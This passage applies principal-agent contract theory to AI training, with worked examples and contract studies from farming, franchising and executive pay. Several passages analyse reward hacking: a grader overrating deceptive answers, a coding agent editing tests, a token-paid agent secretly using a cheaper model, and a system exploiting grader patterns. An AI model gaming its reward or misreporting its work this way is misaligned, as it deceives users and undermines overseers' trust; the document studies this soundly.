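However, a floor on the score can also do harm by making risky actions score better than they should. Suppose an action has even odds of gaining 100 and losing 100, and the designer scores every loss as 0. Its average score is 50 although its average value is 0, so training favours it over a safe action worth 40. Ghatak and Pandey's tenants had the same reason to farm recklessly, because they had no wealth to lose. The designer can fix this by letting scores go negative, but a landlord can't collect losses from a tenant who has no wealth.

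The usual problem of limited liability returns when somebody has to pay an AI agent real money. Ivanov and colleagues note that methods for adjusting learners' rewards typically assume central control over training and leave out the cost of the adjustments. At the last step of one of their examples, the agent can take an action that costs it 0.8 and produces the result the principal wants 90% of the time, or a free action that produces it 10% of the time. The principal values the result at about 1.56. A payment of 1 per success is just enough to make the agent choose the costly action. The agent then receives 0.9 on average for an action that costs it 0.8, and the principal can't recover the difference because payments can't be negative.

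In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a principal with a fixed budget for bonuses, such as a navigation app that offers drivers coupons to explore quiet roads. In one example, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. A second route is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal, and a third is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can persuade the agent to take the second route but not the third. A designer in charge of training would reward the third. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that finding the best use of a limited budget is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

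Customers of language models already face a version of this problem. Dütting and colleagues note that providers usually charge by the token, which is input pay, or by subscription. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, note that an agent paid by the token might write too much, overthink simple problems, or secretly run a cheaper model. They analyse outcome pay instead. The agent chooses a model and a number of tokens, and receives a share of the value of the answer. Each additional token improves the answer by less than the one before.

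Let τ be the smallest share of the answer's value at which the agent finds it worth generating any tokens with a given model. If that is the only model available, the principal's best share is the square root of τ. If τ is 4%, the principal should offer 20%. Accuracy then reaches 80% of the model's ceiling, compared with 96% if the agent kept the full value. The best share is far below the full value (b = 1), even though answer quality has no random component in this setup and neither side is risk-averse. The principal offers a low share because raising it means paying the agent more on the whole value of the answer, and the agent can't pay an upfront fee to compensate.

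Supervision also becomes worth paying for again. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), where payments also can't be negative, a user sees a rough evaluation of a provider's output and decides whether to buy a more careful one before paying the provider. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) restores the right to refuse by letting the agent end the task at any step, collect nothing and incur no further cost.

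It is also hard to penalize an AI agent after it fails. *Agent Contracts* (2026) observes that language-model agents typically exist for one task and then disappear, so no agent is left to sanction. Payment goes to the company that runs the agent, and that company's attitude to risk depends on its finances and management rather than on how the model was trained.

### Keeping the formula secret

Employers and regulators sometimes hide how they will weigh different parts of a job, a tactic that works only because people dislike risk. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the examination. Researchers have made similar proposals for rating English hospitals, which had learned to exploit a published list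 of performance indicators.

In one model, a job has two tasks and the principal wants effort on both. Each agent finds one task easier. If a published formula weights the tasks equally, every agent works only on the easier one. Paying more for the task an agent finds harder would help, but the principal doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because agents can choose the contract that pays more for the task they prefer.

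The alternative is to draw the weights at random and keep the result hidden until the work is done. A risk-averse agent can then insure against the chance that one task won't count by working on both.

Suppose the harder task costs 20% more effort per unit, and a coin flip decides which task earns 1 per unit while the other earns nothing. Their equations then give these effort levels:

| Risk aversion (r) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
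|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In this example, the agent ignores the harder task once r falls below about 0.4. A risk-neutral agent responds only to the average weights, so the coin flip has the same effect as announcing a weight of 1/2 on each task. The principal must also compensate the agent for the gamble that secrecy creates. Ederer and colleagues prove that if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, the principal always does better with some announced formula than with a secret one.

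The same reasoning applies when a designer flips a coin to decide whether to grade each answer for accuracy or for clarity. The average update to the policy is the same as if every answer were graded half on each, though individual updates are noisier, so the uncertainty adds no incentive to balance the two. Random testing is still useful because a system that could tell which test cases counted would have no incentive to pass the rest. But this benefit comes from giving every case some weight on average, which running all the cases would also do.

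A designer who wants balance between the tasks can build it into the formula, for instance by rewarding the lower of the two scores. In the example above, ignoring errors in the scores, even a risk-neutral agent would then put about 0.21 into each task. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that complicated published formulas could beat random ones for people too, but leave them out because they are hard to describe and understand. That objection is sensible for hospitals, but a policy-gradient learner doesn't have to understand the formula that produced its reward.

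### Who bears the remaining risk

Risk still matters when the learner is indifferent to it. On a farm, selling the job to a tenant for a fixed rent moves the risk of bad weather from the landlord to the tenant. Training has no equivalent of the rent, so users and operators bear the actual results, good and bad, while the learner receives only a number.

Suppose one version of a coding agent saves its operator 100 on 99 tasks out of 100 and deletes something worth 1,000 on the remaining task. Another version saves 80 on every task. The first averages 89 per task and the second 80, so training on average reward favours the first. A large company might also prefer the first version, but the one bad task might put a small company out of business.

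Researchers use risk-sensitive objectives for cases like this. One common choice is to maximise the average of the worst 5% of results, known as conditional value at risk. In the example, the worst five of 100 results average −120 for the first version and 80 for the second, so the preference reverses. Here the people affected are the ones who dislike risk, and the designer writes that dislike into the objective on their behalf.

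A learner that is indifferent to risk has no reason to make its results steadier. *The Trade-Off Between Incentives and Endogenous Risk* models an agent who can work to raise average profit and to reduce its variance. When the agent is risk-neutral, the best value of b, the agent's share of the profit, is 1, as in the simpler model, and the agent makes no effort to reduce the variance. In the paper's main numerical version, an agent with risk aversion r = 1 who keeps all the profit cuts the variance to a quarter of its natural level. Risk-averse workers are expensive to pay by results, but some of what they do to reduce their own risk also reduces the risk to everyone else who depends on those results.

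Building risk aversion into a reward can bring back the risk premium as a bias against answers that are hard to grade consistently. Suppose a designer takes the square root of every score to discourage gambles. As in the earlier budget example, a certain 85 then earns a higher average reward than even odds of 144 and 36. But the 144 and 36 might be an erratic grader's scores for an answer that is reliably worth 90. Training would then favour the worse answer because it is easier to grade, even though neither answer exposes the user to risk. A designer therefore needs to separate variation in the results from errors in the scoring.

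The claim that noisy rewards are harmless to the learner also rests on an assumption about welfare. The linear update rule describes how the policy changes, not whether any reward is good or bad for the system that receives it. If reward did affect the system's welfare, its average level would matter too, so lowering every reward by 100 might harm the system even though designers can treat the change as making no difference.

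## Contract results that hold even when the agent is indifferent to risk

In the linear model, a risk-neutral tenant keeps the whole crop, because the crop is exactly what the landlord wants and either of them can weigh it. Many jobs have no such measure. A school wants educated pupils but can base pay only on test scores, and it can't sell the pupils' education to a teacher for a fixed rent. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews six models from the 1990s that all set risk aversion aside, including models of what Gibbons calls "get what you pay for" problems. In models like these, strong outcome pay can be a mistake even when the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0).

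### Measures that reward the wrong work

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) showed that a contract that bases pay on something other than the principal's objective generally falls short of the best possible result, even when the agent is risk-neutral. Baker's simpler 2002 version of the argument treats a job as a list of activities. The agent puts effort a₁ into the first, a₂ into the second, and so on. The value to the principal is f·a, meaning f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, and the performance measure is g·a plus noise with variance σ². The effort costs the agent |a|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts.

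With incentive strength b, an extra unit of effort on activity i earns bgᵢ and costs aᵢ, so the agent sets aᵢ = bgᵢ. Effort is therefore divided in the proportions given by g, whatever the principal values. The principal's choice of b affects only how much of that mixture the agent supplies:

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2 − rb²σ²/2

The best incentive strength is

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

Risk aversion appears only in the term rσ². If r = 0, the surplus is (f·g)²/(2|g|²), while an agent who worked in the proportions the principal wants would produce |f|²/2. Their ratio is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, writes the surplus as the attainable surplus times cos²θ times 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²). Setting r = 0 makes the last factor 1 and leaves cos²θ unchanged.

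Suppose a job consists of four equally valuable activities and the measure counts only the first. Then f = (1, 1, 1, 1), g = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the angle between them is 60°. The best b is 1. The agent puts one unit of effort into the first activity and none into the other three. The surplus is 1/2, a quarter of the attainable 2.

A measure can also count activity that has no value. Suppose only one activity is valuable but the measure responds even more strongly to padding, with f = (1, 0) and g = (1, √3). The angle is again 60°, so the contract again captures a quarter of the attainable surplus, 1/8 out of 1/2. But the best b is now 1/4, because a higher b would induce too much padding. A high b isn't evidence of a good contract, because the loss depends on the angle, while b also depends on the units of the measure.

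When the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0), the principal should choose the measure with the smallest angle, however noisy it is. Risk aversion makes the choice harder. Budde gives an example with one useful task and a second task that is worthless in itself but makes the first easier. One measure counts only the useful task, while the other counts both and has twice the error variance. The second measure gives the principal a higher surplus only if r is above 2. At r = 0, the first measure achieves the full attainable surplus and the second achieves three-quarters of it.

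The second measure's plain angle in that example is 45°, which would imply a loss of half rather than a quarter. Budde explains that the simple cosine assumes that doing one task doesn't make another easier or harder. The loss depends on how far the effort the agent supplies is from the effort the principal wants. Because the second task makes the first easier, the principal wants the agent to do some of it too, one unit for every two of the useful task. An agent paid for both tasks does them in equal amounts, which is closer to that ideal than the angle between f and g implies.

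### Waste in place of a risk premium

A manager who can doctor the accounts creates a similar problem. In one of Prendergast's extensions from 2002, effort costs a risk-neutral agent ce²/2, and inflating the measure by m costs Km²/2 and produces nothing. The best share is then

b = 1/(1 + c/K)

If c = 1 and K = 1/2, b is 1/3 and the surplus is 1/6, as in the worked example with r = 2 and σ² = 1. The contract loses 1/9 to the effort the agent spends on inflating the measure, the same amount it lost to the risk premium in that example. A landlord who could see honest effort and pay for it directly would again gain 1/3.

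Holmström and Milgrom pointed out in their 1991 multitask paper that the cost of manipulation can be chosen to give exactly the same incentives as the model with risk. The argument for input pay can therefore apply to learning systems with the same numbers, even without a risk premium. This assumes that the agent can't fake the inputs too.

In Baker's 1992 model, the mismatch varies from one occasion to the next. In Prendergast's version, effort e adds e to the principal's value and μe to the measure. The multiplier μ averages 1, and only the agent knows it before starting work. If μ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the agent works only when it is 2. The best b is then 1/(1 + variance of μ) = 1/2, and the surplus is 1/4, half of what steady effort would produce.

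If the agent learned μ only after working, μ would be ordinary noise. A risk-neutral agent would respond to its average of 1, so the best b would be 1 and there would be no loss. A principal who sees only erratic scores may not be able to tell whether the agent learned μ before or after working.

The same distinction applies to graders used in training. Suppose a grader gives no credit for careful reasoning on half of all prompts and double credit on the rest. If the system can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, the average reward for care is correct and it learns to be careful everywhere. If the subject or wording of a prompt reveals which kind it is, the system can learn to be careful only where the grader gives credit for it. Grading errors are harmless on average only if they are unrelated to anything the system can detect or influence.

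### Work that nobody measures

Holmström and Milgrom's main example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which test scores measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. They mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. The model also applies to teachers who don't cheat, because it requires only that their time and attention be limited.

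Let B₁ and B₂ be the values to the school of an extra unit of effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is how much a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for attention.

The teacher is paid b₁ per unit of measured basic skills and works on them until the marginal cost reaches b₁. Higher-order thinking earns the teacher nothing, so the teacher works on it until its marginal cost is zero. One more unit of work on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking by C₁₂, so the teacher cuts that teaching by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The net value to the school of the extra unit is therefore B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. With this cut, the marginal cost of basic skills rises by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ per unit.

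If the school raises b₁ slightly, it gains the net value minus b₁ on each extra unit, and the risk premium grows at the rate rb₁σ². The best b₁ balances the two:

b₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

In the formula for b₁, risk aversion appears only in the denominator, while the harm to the other task appears in the numerator. If B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and σ² are all 1 and C₁₂ is 1/2, then b₁ is 0.2 at r = 2 and 0.5 at r = 0. A single-task model would give 1 at r = 0.

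With a risk-neutral teacher and b₁ = 0.5, effort on basic skills rises by 2/3, effort on higher-order thinking falls by 1/3, and the surplus is 1/6 higher than under a flat wage. If the school sets b₁ to 1, both changes in effort double and the gain disappears, because the extra work on basic skills is then worth only as much as the neglected work plus the teacher's additional effort. A school that could measure both tasks would gain 2/3 over a flat wage.

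These efforts are changes from what the teacher would do for a flat wage, so a fall of 1/3 is possible only if the teacher was already doing at least that much without extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom stress this assumption. Economists usually leave such effort out of single-task models because it doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks, it matters because the school can lose it. Similarly, a language model may already write readable code or admit uncertainty at the start of training, even though the new reward depends on neither.

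The formula can also give values of b₁ outside the range from 0 to 1. If C₁₂ is −1/2, so that teaching basic skills makes the other task easier, b₁ at r = 0 is 1.5, because the bonus has to pay for both benefits. If the tasks compete and higher-order thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, b₁ is −0.5, and the school would want to penalise good test results. A teacher who can lower the scores without effort would then do so. The school may therefore do best to pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

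In Holmström and Milgrom's model of home repairs, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, "even if the contractor is risk neutral". The contractor divides time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and getting the details right, which the homeowner can't. The contractor finds an hour of either equally hard, so any bonus for finishing on schedule moves all the contractor's effort there. The job is then worthless to the homeowner because the details get no attention.

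This depends on how the contractor behaves on a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and that up to that limit they will divide their time as the client asks. Similarly, when a learning system gets the same reward for every answer, training doesn't favor any change in its behavior, so the designer gets whatever the starting model does when given instructions. That is a reasonable option only if the starting model follows instructions well.

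Another of the paper's results does depend on risk aversion. Holmström and Milgrom compare an employee, who uses the firm's equipment, with an independent contractor, who owns the equipment and therefore bears any loss in its value. When the agent is indifferent to risk (r = 0), the firm gets the best possible result from a contractor with b = 1, so the model gives no reason to hire an employee. Employment becomes better only when risk aversion and noise are large enough. They add that badly measured output, instead of risk, could produce a similar trade-off.

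A principal can also protect unmeasured work without changing how the agent is paid. Holmström and Milgrom suggest restricting the activities that compete with it, or giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. Similarly, a designer can make the test files read-only so that a coding agent can't pass a test by editing it. This controls inputs directly and works whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

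Another option is to choose an agent who already cares about the unmeasured task. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company may do better with a manager biased towards a badly measured goal such as social impact, because it can then offer strong incentives for profit without distorting how the manager allocates resources. In the school example, a teacher who personally values each unit of higher-order teaching at 1 would divide effort correctly with b₁ = 1. By the same reasoning, a designer can reward passing tests more strongly if the starting model is already strongly inclined to write readable code.

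### A noisy measure and a missing one

Holmström and Milgrom represent an unmeasured task as one with infinite error variance. For a risk-averse agent, this is a good approximation, because a very noisy measure is almost as useless as none. It is a bad approximation for a risk-neutral one. Suppose the school in the example finds a way to measure higher-order thinking. Their general formula then gives the following results, with surplus counted from the flat wage:

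| Measure of higher-order thinking | b₁ and b₂ at r = 2 | Surplus at r = 2 | b₁ and b₂ at r = 0 | Surplus at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.167 | 1 and 1 | 0.667 |
| Error variance 100 | 0.20 and 0.004 | 0.068 | 1 and 1 | 0.667 |
| No measure | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

Replacing a missing measure with a very poor one raises the surplus by only about 0.002 when the agent is risk-averse (r = 2), but quadruples it when the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0). Measures that employers would reasonably reject for a risk-averse agent can therefore be valuable for a risk-neutral one. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* studies a principal who pays for additional measures so that a risk-neutral agent with limited funds will divide effort better.

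A designer who rewards code for passing tests might add quick human ratings of readability, even if the raters often disagree. But the ratings must be right on average, and their errors must not follow a pattern the system can exploit. If raters reliably prefer code with many comments, collecting more ratings won't remove that bias. Training on noisy ratings also needs more samples, which the economists' models don't account for.

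### Not knowing the best method

The models so far assume that the principal knows what the agent ought to do. Prendergast's 2002 paper drops that assumption. Its example is a construction company with long experience in Canada and little in Armenia. Headquarters knows how to run a Canadian project, so it makes most of the decisions and pays the manager a salary with a small bonus. It has little idea how to run an Armenian one, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit. The standard theory predicts the reverse, because luck affects results more in Armenia.

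Everyone in the formal model is risk-neutral. There are two tasks, and the agent has time for only one. Each task's output is the agent's effort plus a return drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The agent sees both returns before choosing, while the principal sees neither. The agent also gets a small private benefit B from one of the tasks, and the principal doesn't know which.

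Suppose the principal monitors effort and pays for it. The agent works properly but chooses the more enjoyable task, which has an average return of 0. If the principal pays on output with b = 1, the agent chooses the task with the higher return. The higher of two such draws averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. But that task is the enjoyable one only half the time, so the average private benefit falls from B to B/2. Outcome pay is therefore better when

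σ/√π > extra cost of monitoring output + B/2

If monitoring output costs 0.5 more than monitoring effort and B is 0.2, outcome pay is better once σ exceeds about 1.06. With three possible tasks, the threshold falls to about 0.75, because the agent's knowledge is more useful when there are more options. Greater uncertainty favours outcome pay here, whereas the formula with r predicts the opposite. In the linear model, σ measures luck that arrives after the agent has acted, while in Prendergast's model it measures how much the agent knows that the principal doesn't.

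The threshold also depends on how well the agent's tastes match the principal's interests. If the correlation between the enjoyable task and the productive one is 0.5, the threshold doubles to about 2.1, since an agent paid for effort will often choose well anyway. The principal can also compromise by ruling out the least promising tasks and letting the agent choose among the rest.

A learner doesn't start with the manager's knowledge of Armenia. It has to find the better method by trying both, which it can't do if the reward prevents it from using one of them. Scoring each step against an approved solution makes sense when the designer knows the best solution, but otherwise it can keep the system from finding a better one. Prendergast also assumes that monitoring output costs more than monitoring input. In mathematics, checking a final answer against a key usually costs less than judging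 each step, which strengthens the case for outcome reward.

Prendergast's argument seems to conflict with the multitask model on complex jobs. Holmström and Milgrom argue for weak incentives because some of the work goes unmeasured, while Prendergast argues for strong ones because the principal can't say what the agent should do. Both arguments hold when the agent is indifferent to risk (r = 0). Which one applies depends on whether the principal has a good overall measure of the result. A franchised restaurant's profits provide one, but there may be nothing comparable for a research assistant whose report is hard to check.

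Prendergast recognises that the model's prediction can reverse if uncertainty also makes the measure easier to manipulate. A surgeon whose pay depends on death rates can lower them by avoiding difficult patients. Colleagues would probably notice this in routine appendix operations, but not in experimental surgery, which has few guidelines. Prendergast represents this by letting the variance of Baker's multiplier μ rise with σ², so that effort becomes more distorted as the best method becomes less certain.

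But the reversal is less complete than Prendergast describes. Suppose the variance of μ is 100σ², monitoring output is now 0.1 cheaper than monitoring effort, and B is negligible. Outcome pay is then better when σ is below about 0.06 or above about 0.69, and input pay is better in between. Outcome pay is better at high σ because the loss from the distortion can't exceed the value of effort, which is 1/2 in this version, while the benefit of choosing the right task grows without limit.

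The last switch back to outcome pay is probably unrealistic. The best b has fallen to about 0.02 by then, so the agent receives only 2% of the gain from choosing the better task. Even a slight preference for the other task, which the calculation leaves out, could outweigh that share. So outcome pay is a good response to ignorance about methods only while the measure of results remains trustworthy.

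### Incentive strength in training

On a farm, doubling b makes the tenant work harder because the cost of effort stays the same. In training, doubling every reward may not change the result. If the objective is only average reward, the same policy is optimal before and after the doubling. The basic policy-gradient update does become twice as large, but doubling the step size would have the same effect. Advice to weaken incentives therefore has no direct meaning for such a system.

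A KL penalty gives the model a counterpart to the teacher's cost. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Doubling the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving β. Wang and colleagues call 1/β the reward strength, and it is the closest counterpart to b. The penalty is lowest, at zero, when the policy matches the starting model, just as the teacher's cost is lowest at the amount of work they would do unpaid.

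Suppose a starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a deceptive one 0.1% of the time. The answers are worth 1, 2 and 0 to the user. The grader scores the first two correctly but gives the deceptive answer 4. The formula then gives these results:

| Reward strength (1/β) | Share of deceptive answers | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.10 |
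| 1 | 1.7% | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.16 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.44 |

The best incentive strength is about 1.5, although nothing in the example is averse to risk. This limit comes entirely from the one deceptive answer that the grader overrates. If the grader gave that answer its true value of 0, the average value would keep rising towards 2 as the designer increased the strength.

In the economic models, the school has to compensate the teacher for effort, whereas a designer has no reason to mind the KL divergence for its own sake. With a perfect reward, the designer would want the penalty as small as possible. The penalty is useful because the reward is imperfect and staying near the starting model is fairly safe.

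Wang and colleagues treat the choice similarly. In their example of the politically slanted model, strengthening the reward for neutral answers raises the user's average benefit from 1.23 to 1.69. They also prove that the distance from the starting model is limited by the cap on the reward divided by β, so lowering the cap or raising the penalty tightens this limit. In their experiments, they raise the reward strength of each standard method and keep the value that performs best before reward hacking (scoring highly without doing what the designer wanted) or garbled output begins.

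### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI systems. An answer has many qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among all the qualities, with diminishing returns to each. It behaves as if its weight on each quality were a mixture of the user's weight and the evaluator's, with the evaluator's share given by a number λ between 0 and 1. The evaluator's weight on an unmeasured quality is zero.

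Their main result is that the system puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities. If λ is above zero, these qualities lose weight relative to all the others, so they lose effort too. The proof is sound given the assumptions and contains no noise or risk aversion, so it is a good demonstration that the multitask problem doesn't depend on r. However, it shows neglect rather than active deception, and it takes λ as given, so the model can't be used to work out how strong the reward should be.

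Wang and Huang also offer an index to predict which qualities the system will overdo. For each quality, they divide the system's weight by the user's weight, and predict too much effort if the ratio is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This is wrong, because the budget is fixed and only relative weights matter. Suppose the user weights two qualities at 1 each. The evaluator gives the first a weight of 0.9 and doesn't measure the second, and λ is 0.5. The system's weights are then 0.95 and 0.5, so the index predicts too little effort on both, which is impossible if the system uses its whole budget. If quality is the square root of effort, the first gets 78% of the effort instead of half. The index would work if it compared each ratio with those of the other qualities instead of with 1.

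Wang and Huang also find that, for agents that use tools, the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the fraction of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but a count of qualities doesn't show how much each one matters. If most of the interactions are trivial, an evaluator could miss nearly all of them and lose little.

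Baker's model shows the flaw in their further argument that a single overall score can't solve the problem because it compresses every quality into one number. One score is enough if it gives each quality the same weight as the user does. A harvest, for example, is a single number, and a tenant who keeps all of it has the right incentive for every kind of work that affects it. Even many scores can fail if they all omit the same quality.

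Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model progressively larger sets of tools and checking whether the qualities the evaluation doesn't measure get worse. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable system might put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that more capability could then leave the user worse off. They call both ideas conjectures because the proofs are incomplete.

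## Contract records and experiments with people

Economists can test the risk explanation of pay against the contracts that employers and landlords sign. The linear model's formula, b = 1/(1 + rcσ²), predicts weaker outcome pay where results are noisier. If a sharecropper's best share is 1/2, doubling the variance cuts it to 1/3. If an executive's best share is $3.25 per $1,000, doubling the variance cuts it almost in half. Differences this large should show up in contract records if risk is the main reason for weak incentives.

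### Twenty-six studies of contracts

Prendergast collected the studies economists had published or circulated by 2002 and sorted them by whether incentives rose or fell with risk. A result counts only if it is significant at the 5% level, meaning that if there were no relationship, chance would produce a result at least as strong no more than one time in 20.

| Contracts | Weaker incentives where risk is higher | Stronger incentives where risk is higher | No significant relationship |
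|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchises | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Other work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 11 |

The last group covers sales staff, Japanese subcontractors, timber and natural gas contracts, Californian gold mining and one study of workers in many sectors.

If risk and incentives were unrelated everywhere, chance would produce less than one significant result in each direction among 26 studies. Economists found four in the direction the model predicts and eleven in the opposite direction. This count is crude because it gives small and large studies equal weight and ignores the size of the effects. It also depends on how Prendergast classified mixed results. In one study of executives, a simple regression showed weaker incentives at riskier firms, but the relationship disappeared with a more elaborate method, so Prendergast counted it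 as no relationship. Even so, many results would have to be reclassified before the table supported the model.

The best evidence for the trade-off comes from executive pay. In *The Other Side of the Tradeoff*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1998) studied a comprehensive sample of executives at large corporations. They found that pay responded less to performance at firms whose performance varied more, both for chief executives and for other highly paid executives. They also found that researchers who ignore this variance will underestimate how strongly pay responds to performance.

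Another of their results fits the risk explanation less well. A board could protect its executives from some risk by comparing the firm with its competitors, so that an industry-wide slump wouldn't reduce their pay. This would remove some luck from pay without weakening the reward for effort. But Aggarwal and Samwick found little evidence that boards make such comparisons. Under the model, a board that weakens incentives to spare executives from risk should also make these comparisons.

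### Farm leases and franchises

A North American farmer who rents land usually signs either a cash lease with a fixed rent (b = 1) or a crop-share lease, which leaves part of the risk with the landowner. The model therefore predicts more share leases for riskier crops.

Allen and Lueck (1999), in *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, tested this and other implications of the model on more than 4,000 individual farm contracts. The standard model with risk aversion failed in case after case, while models with risk-neutral parties got some support. In 1992 they had studied the choice between cash and share leases using a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of one option over another. They measured risk by how much a crop's yield varied relative to its average. According to Prendergast's table, farmers kept more of the output where yields varied more.

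Later researchers disagreed about the role of risk, but they often found that the tenant's finances mattered. *Economic Evaluation of Cropshare and Cash Lease Contracts* (Janssen, Cole and colleagues, 2002) examined 1,071 leases from Nebraska and South Dakota and found that the tenant's age, capital and relationship with the landlord mattered more than how the tenant used the land or managed the crop. *Choice among leasing contracts in farm real estate*, a study of the Midwest, found that cash leases were more likely for farmers with greater net worth and for farmers with more variable income. The income finding contradicts the risk-sharing model. Slides from AgManager.info (2020) list one later study whose estimates fit the model and one whose estimates go against it. The slides also report new estimates based on direct measures of tenants' and landowners' risk aversion, which earlier work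 had lacked, and the estimates for crop risk support the model.

A company with many outlets faces a similar choice. It can pay a manager a salary to run a store, or sell a franchise to someone who runs the store and lives off its profits. If risk were the main consideration, companies would keep their riskiest stores and pay the managers a salary. In three of the five studies that Prendergast lists, companies were more likely to franchise in riskier settings, and in the other two there was no clear relationship.

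Prendergast also lists eight studies, including two of the five on risk, that measured the cost of supervision by distance from headquarters, rural location, low population density or the absence of other franchises nearby. In all eight, companies franchised more where that cost was higher. One would expect this if companies use outcome pay where they can't easily observe the work, whether or not franchisees dislike risk.

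### Why contract records can mislead

None of this proves that people are indifferent to risk, because landlords and tenants choose each other. Suppose there are two crops, a safe one with a variance of 1 and a risky one with a variance of 4, and two tenants, a cautious one with r = 2 and a bold one with r = 1/4. With c = 1, the formula gives these shares:

| | Safe crop | Risky crop |
|---|---|---|
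| Cautious tenant (r = 2) | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Bold tenant (r = 1/4) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Either tenant would get a smaller share on the risky crop than on the safe one, as the model predicts. But the bold tenant may take the risky crop and the cautious tenant the safe one. A researcher who sees only the crops and the contracts will then record shares of 0.50 on the risky crop and 0.33 on the safe one, so incentives will appear to rise with risk.

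Ackerberg and Botticini (2002), in *Endogenous Matching and the Empirical Determinants of Contract Form*, addressed this problem with records of contracts between landlords and tenants in early Renaissance Tuscany. They used a tenant's wealth as a stand-in for the ability to bear risk. Prendergast reports that once they controlled for matching, wealthier tenants were more likely to rent for a fixed sum. This is evidence of risk sharing, since tenants who could better withstand a bad harvest bore more of the risk.

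This evidence isn't conclusive, because limited liability would produce the same pattern among risk-neutral tenants. A poor tenant may be unable to pay the rent after a bad harvest. Limited liability could also explain the result for the Midwestern farmers with greater net worth. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to measure attitudes to risk separately from wealth.

Matching can exaggerate the trade-off as well as hide it. Prendergast thinks it reasonable to suppose that bolder farmers take riskier crops. But Marini, Polidori and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Incentives in a Principal–Agent Model with Endogenous Technology*, mention that wealthier peasants in medieval sharecropping tended to farm the safer crops. If the bold tenant in the example takes the safe crop, the recorded shares are 0.80 and 0.11, and the trade-off looks stronger than it is for either tenant.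 So researchers can't attribute every failure of the prediction to matching unless they know who took which crop.

Marini and colleagues add that the principal may choose how risky the work is. Suppose a landlord can use an ordinary method with c = 1 and σ² = 1, or an ambitious one that halves the cost of effort to c = 0.5 but raises σ² to 5.5. With a tenant whose r is 2, the ordinary method yields a higher surplus, 0.167 against 0.154, and the best share is 0.33. With a less risk-averse tenant whose r is 1, the ambitious method yields more, 0.267 against 0.25, and the best share falls to 0.27. The less risk-averse tenant gets weaker incentives because the landlord chooses riskier work for a tenant who tolerates more risk.

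Records also rarely show how much freedom a worker has. In uncertain settings, a principal may leave decisions to the agent and use outcome pay to guide those decisions. Prendergast explains the positive results this way, citing C. H. Hanumantha Rao's 1971 study of farms in Andhra Pradesh, India. Tobacco yields there were much less certain than rice yields, but tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent. Rao argued that this was because they had more decisions to make. Land that suits rice seldom suits anything else, so a 10% rise in the relative price of rice increased the area under rice by less than 1%. Tobacco farmers had more ways to respond to prices, so it mattered more that they kept the gains.

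If this explanation is right, the positive relationship should disappear among workers with the same amount of freedom. Prendergast found only one test, a 1992 study by Francine Lafontaine, who measured risk by the likelihood of bankruptcy. Franchising was significantly more common where risk was higher, but among franchises, royalty rates were lower where risk was higher. Prendergast takes this as support, but a royalty is normally the franchisor's cut of sales, so a lower one would leave the franchisee with stronger incentives, again the opposite of what the standard model predicts. The royalty result is also too weak to settle the matter, with a t-statistic of only 1.4 (about 2 is the usual threshold for significance).

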